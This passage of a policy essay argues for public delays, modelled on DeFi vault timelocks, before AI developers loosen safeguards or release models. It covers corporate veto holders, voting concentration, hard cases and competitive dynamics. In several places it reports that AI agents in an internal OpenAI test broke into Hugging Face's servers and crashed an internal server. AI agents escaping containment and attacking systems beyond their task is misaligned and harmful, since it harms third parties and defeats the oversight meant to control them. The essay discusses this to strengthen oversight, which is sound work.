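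The premise about other routes is the weakest. A developer's partners can also release its model, and its own staff can use a model the public has never heard of. The news site NeuronFeed reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. A developer could write the delay into its partners' contracts, but outsiders would still have to take its word about private use.

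They could get somewhat better evidence from the staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. In one, five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned work is under way. Employees could similarly sign that nobody outside a named test group had used a pending model. A secret release would then require several people to lie in writing, and any of them might report it. That makes cheating riskier but does not prove that no other route exists.

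The premise about quick shortening may not hold, because a board can repeal any delay it adopts, just as Anthropic removed its promise to pause. A company can prevent this by making the promise to an outsider who must agree before the company can end it. OpenAI has already done so on other matters in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the terms on which the state accepted OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the business, a change in its mission, a cut in the nonprofit's special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't start if the notice leaves out required information. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

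This agreement closely resembles a timelock, but it covers the company's structure, not its models. Adding deployment changes to the list would be easy, but giving a company a reason to sign would be harder. OpenAI had a reason in 2025 because it wanted the attorney general not to object to its restructuring. No developer needs a similar concession to change a safety filter.

### Private decisions and concentrated votes

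Like AI companies, DeFi vault curators decide in private, and their timelocks still bind them. Even in protocols that hold public votes, a few people have most of the power.

Token holders at Compound and at Uniswap, a large exchange, must assign their votes to themselves or somebody else before the votes count. In November 2022, according to Messias and colleagues, the ten largest voters held 57.86% of the assigned votes at Compound and 44.72% at Uniswap. Three investment firms held a third of the assigned votes at Compound. It took an average of 2.84 voters to supply half of the votes cast on a Compound proposal, and never more than five.

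Dotan, Yaish and colleagues (2023), in *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi*, measured how few tokens took part and how rarely voters disagreed:

| Protocol | Tokens used in an average vote | Proposals that passed with over 99% in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Aave | 3.7% | 76% |
| Compound | 11.2% | 62% |
| Uniswap | 6.4% | 67% |

These figures are several years old, but newer work reaches similar conclusions. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports Gini coefficients above 0.94 for voting power at five protocols, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one holder has everything. Thousands of nearly empty accounts push the coefficient towards 1 whatever the large holders do, so these values are less striking than they sound. Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, argues that the protocols' own rules are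 part of the cause. Protocols introduced token registration, staking (locking tokens up) and delegation to improve security or participation, but all three help to concentrate votes.

Many timelocks work without broad participation because even three dominant voters have to wait. Of the 105 proposals that reached Compound's timelock, 101 went ahead and four were cancelled during the wait. The count doesn't show how many of the four were harmful, since proposers can also withdraw their own proposals.

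The people who control execution can even override a vote. At Convex Finance, token holders vote on a separate website, and three of five keyholders then carry out the result. The keyholders can refuse to carry out a decision the majority approved if they think it would do harm. Similarly, OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

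Who votes still affects which changes enter the timelock. Alameda Research, a trading firm and one of the largest issuers of the token WBTC, got Compound to accept WBTC as collateral. The delay gave others notice of that change but did not make it less self-serving.

The main obstacles for AI are therefore private test results and private execution, rather than private decisions. Depositors can simulate a pending change without knowing the curator's reasons, whereas people who object to a new model would depend largely on the developer's private test results. A vault also executes its changes in public, unlike a developer. Publishing board minutes would solve neither problem, but outside testing would help with the evidence and attested servers would help with execution.

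### People who have no exit

Depositors can withdraw and businesses can usually switch models, but someone harmed by a model they don't use has neither option.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was in this position in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its servers. Hugging Face could not have prevented this by cancelling a subscription. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

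AI developers also have less reason to listen to people who don't pay them. A vault curator who proposes a bad change loses deposits, but these people can hurt a developer only through its reputation or in court. They need someone with the power to stop a change on their behalf.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power of this kind. It belongs to the nonprofit, and under the agreement with California it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the ordinary release decision to the chief executive or a delegate. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back.

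Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do much more. Its members are part-time directors, the campaign found no sign of staff dedicated to oversight, and the contract that sets out its approval right is not public. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The exceptions include Kolter and the researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and is only an observer on the company's board.

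At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on a contested release.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that under the company's own safety framework, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve the assessment, so either can veto it.

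The Trust's wider power is less secure than its four seats out of seven suggest. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that on 7 October, before Anthropic listed its shares, one of those four seats was vacant and the chief executive could break a tie. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year.

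The attorneys general of California and Delaware are more independent but less involved in the decision. Both receive advance notice of major changes to OpenAI's governance, but not of new models. Delaware's Kathy Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025), "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to." A lawsuit must allege a breach of some duty, and a judge may need longer than 14 days to decide even an urgent request.

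Large customers could bargain for more. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate notice when promised protections change, a right to have the problem fixed and, where feasible, a right to end the contract. These terms would protect the buyer directly, but they would protect everyone else only if the developer feared losing the buyer's business.

| Possible veto holder | Can stop a release alone? | Hears about it beforehand? | Independent of the developer? |
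|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| State attorneys general | No, they must go to court | Not by right | Yes |
| Anthropic's Trust | Only in some cases | In those cases | Partly |
| European Commission | Yes, within the EU | Sometimes | Yes |
| Courts | Yes, if someone sues | No | Yes |
| Large customers | No | If their contract says so | Yes |

OpenAI's committee is the closest equivalent to a vault's guardian. With a public delay, the committee would have a fixed period for its review, and everyone else would know when to send it evidence. But it would need staff to read that evidence, and someone would need the power to challenge the committee if it did nothing.

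### Four hard cases

If tightening takes effect at once and only loosening has to wait, many ordinary changes are easy to classify. Some important ones are not.

Suppose a developer learns that a jailbreak makes its chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent. It can block those requests with a filter immediately and publish the entry afterwards. Retraining the model might fix the problem more thoroughly, but new weights would also change thousands of other answers, and nobody can establish within hours that all of them have become safer. The developer should therefore delay releasing the retrained model and rely on the filter in the meantime. If no filter is good enough, the developer can switch the model off, although that can also cause harm if a hospital or a security team depends on it.

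An emergency exception for new weights might still be necessary. Beanstalk's attacker used an emergency rule that applied to any proposal, so this exception should cover only the file that fixes the fault. The developer could start using that file immediately, but would have to publish it for the usual 14 days of review and withdraw it if the guardian objected.

A change that strengthens one safeguard and weakens another is harder to classify. Imagine that 1,000 people a week ask a chatbot for help with chemical weapons and another 1,000 ask for help with cyberattacks. An update has these effects:

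| Type of request | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 100 | 30 |
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 90 |

The total falls from 150 to 120, which looks like tightening. But if an answered cyberattack request does w times as much harm as an answered chemical one, the change in harm is

40w − 70

The update makes things worse whenever w is above 1.75. Reasonable people could disagree about whether w is above or below 1.75, and the developer has an interest in choosing the value that supports the decision it prefers.

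A cautious rule would treat a change as loosening if any safeguard got worse, which would send nearly every new model into the queue. If a developer runs 20 independent safety tests, and each has a 5% chance of showing a decline where there is none, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The queue is tolerable for new weights, which a developer releases every few weeks or months, but it would block useful fixes to filters. A developer could split a filter update into its parts, apply the stricter parts immediately and hold back the rest, but it can't split a set of weights that way.

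A company can also strengthen some safety promises while weakening others. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU law. The new framework is stronger than the older Preparedness Framework in one respect, because OpenAI faces penalties in California for breaking it. But Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework omits the promise to stop development at critical danger levels and says only that the company "may" seek outside input on its tests. OpenAI kept the older framework in force, so whether its promises became stronger or weaker overall depends on which document people expect it to follow under pressure.

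A model used only inside the company may never go through a deployment change. A timelock delays decisions that people submit, so it can't prevent an unplanned escape. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face from an internal test, though nobody had proposed to let them out.

A timelock could have applied to some of the human decisions around the escape. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Under a timelock, the company could have stopped a test at once, because that tightens restrictions, but restarting one after a security failure loosens them and would have required a wait. If the rule had required seven days' notice to the safety committee before any restart, the tests could not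 have resumed until at least 11 July, even if the company had filed the notice on the day of the crash. The committee would have had a chance to ask what had gone wrong, though it might have missed the problem too.

Public notice is harder here because an entry would reveal to rivals and spies that an unreleased model exists. Confidential notice to inspectors may be the best substitute. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI companies and compares them to the resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at nuclear power plants since 1978. OpenAI's older framework covers models used internally, whereas the newer one mostly covers models released outside the company.

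Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of loosening, because the developer can't recall them and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. A delay therefore helps only if people find problems before the release. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a serious hidden danger and outside testers have a 3% chance of discovering it each day. They have a 31% chance of finding it during a 12-day wait and an 84% chance during a 60-day wait. A 12-day wait that is adequate for a hosted model may therefore be much too short for open weights.

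Developers should wait to release open weights unless somebody shows that the delay itself is doing damage, because they can't reverse a release that proves dangerous but can still publish later if the wait proves unnecessary. Waiting does keep defenders from studying the model on their own machines and leaves customers dependent on one company. It also prevents little harm if a rival has already published an equally capable model.

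### When rivals do not wait

A developer that delays its releases loses sales and perhaps its lead. Suppose it plans to release a model on 1 March and a rival plans to release a similar one on 11 March. A 14-day delay would put the developer four days behind the rival instead of ten days ahead.

As long as the developer's researchers can use each new model during the wait, every release is 14 days late and the delay does not grow. If the rule also covers internal use, and each model helps to build the next, the delays may accumulate, and after six models the developer could be up to 84 days behind. Closing the gap for internal models therefore puts a developer that delays alone at a much greater disadvantage.

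Anthropic's pause in November 2026 gives some idea of what a short delay costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news. This doesn't show that a delay costs the company nothing, because investors may have expected something worse or taken the pause as a sign of a powerful model. The accounts differ on what Anthropic postponed. Nolan and Johnson describe a delay to the release, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January. Delaying training holds up later models more than delaying a release does.

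Anthropic can afford a delay of a few weeks. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that it had $131 billion on hand in October, though it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A smaller developer might not survive the same delay. Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch, so they know in advance whether they could tolerate the cost of using their own safeguards.

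The deeper difficulty is that each company may prefer to ship regardless of what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the invented example below, a company that ships early while its rival waits takes business worth 5 from the rival. Each company also loses 3 for every early release, whichever company makes it, through accidents and lost public trust. The figures are the developer's own results.

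| | Rival waits | Rival ships at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0 | −8 |
| Developer ships at once | 2 | −6 |

Shipping at once is better for the developer in both columns. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up at −6 when they could have had 0.

Vault curators compete too, but many accept delays because depositors want the protection and can take their money elsewhere, and because Morpho excludes vaults with short delays from its app. Many of the people an AI delay would protect aren't customers, so developers gain less business by adopting one. A cloud company that sells access to many models could copy Morpho and list only developers that observe a minimum delay, but it would lose business by excluding the others.

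A reciprocal delay, in which each developer promises to wait only while the others do, changes the calculation. A company that broke the deal would gain its 2 only until its rival also started shipping early, and then both would fall to −6. Releases suit this kind of bargain because a rival can see an early public launch on the first day. Secret research is much harder to police. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two well-known models took no more computing than eight advanced chips could supply, which is too little for anyone to detect reliably.

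Anthropic has offered something similar for development itself. Lawfare quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". According to the same article, uncertainty over antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, since an agreement among competitors to hold back products can look like collusion. *Coordinated Pausing* had earlier proposed that all frontier developers pause together if tests found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

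Some critics think AI companies will never agree to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. Since then, OpenAI has paused some training after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic has announced a six-week delay, so individual companies will slow down briefly on their own. Neither company made its pause depend on a rival's or committed to repeating it.

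A legal requirement would remove the antitrust problem and much of the advantage of defecting. It could require every developer that serves customers in the country, including foreign ones, to give 14 days' notice before loosening a safeguard. Some people in the industry support government involvement. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

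*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Notice of deployment changes is not listed separately, but it would fit with the auditing rules.

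National law does not apply to developers that serve only foreign customers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. This objection is weaker against a two-week delay on releases, which sets a leading country back at most two weeks if its researchers can keep working. It applies fully to open weights, because a foreign developer that publishes a dangerous model without waiting exposes people in every country to its risks, including countries whose developers wait.
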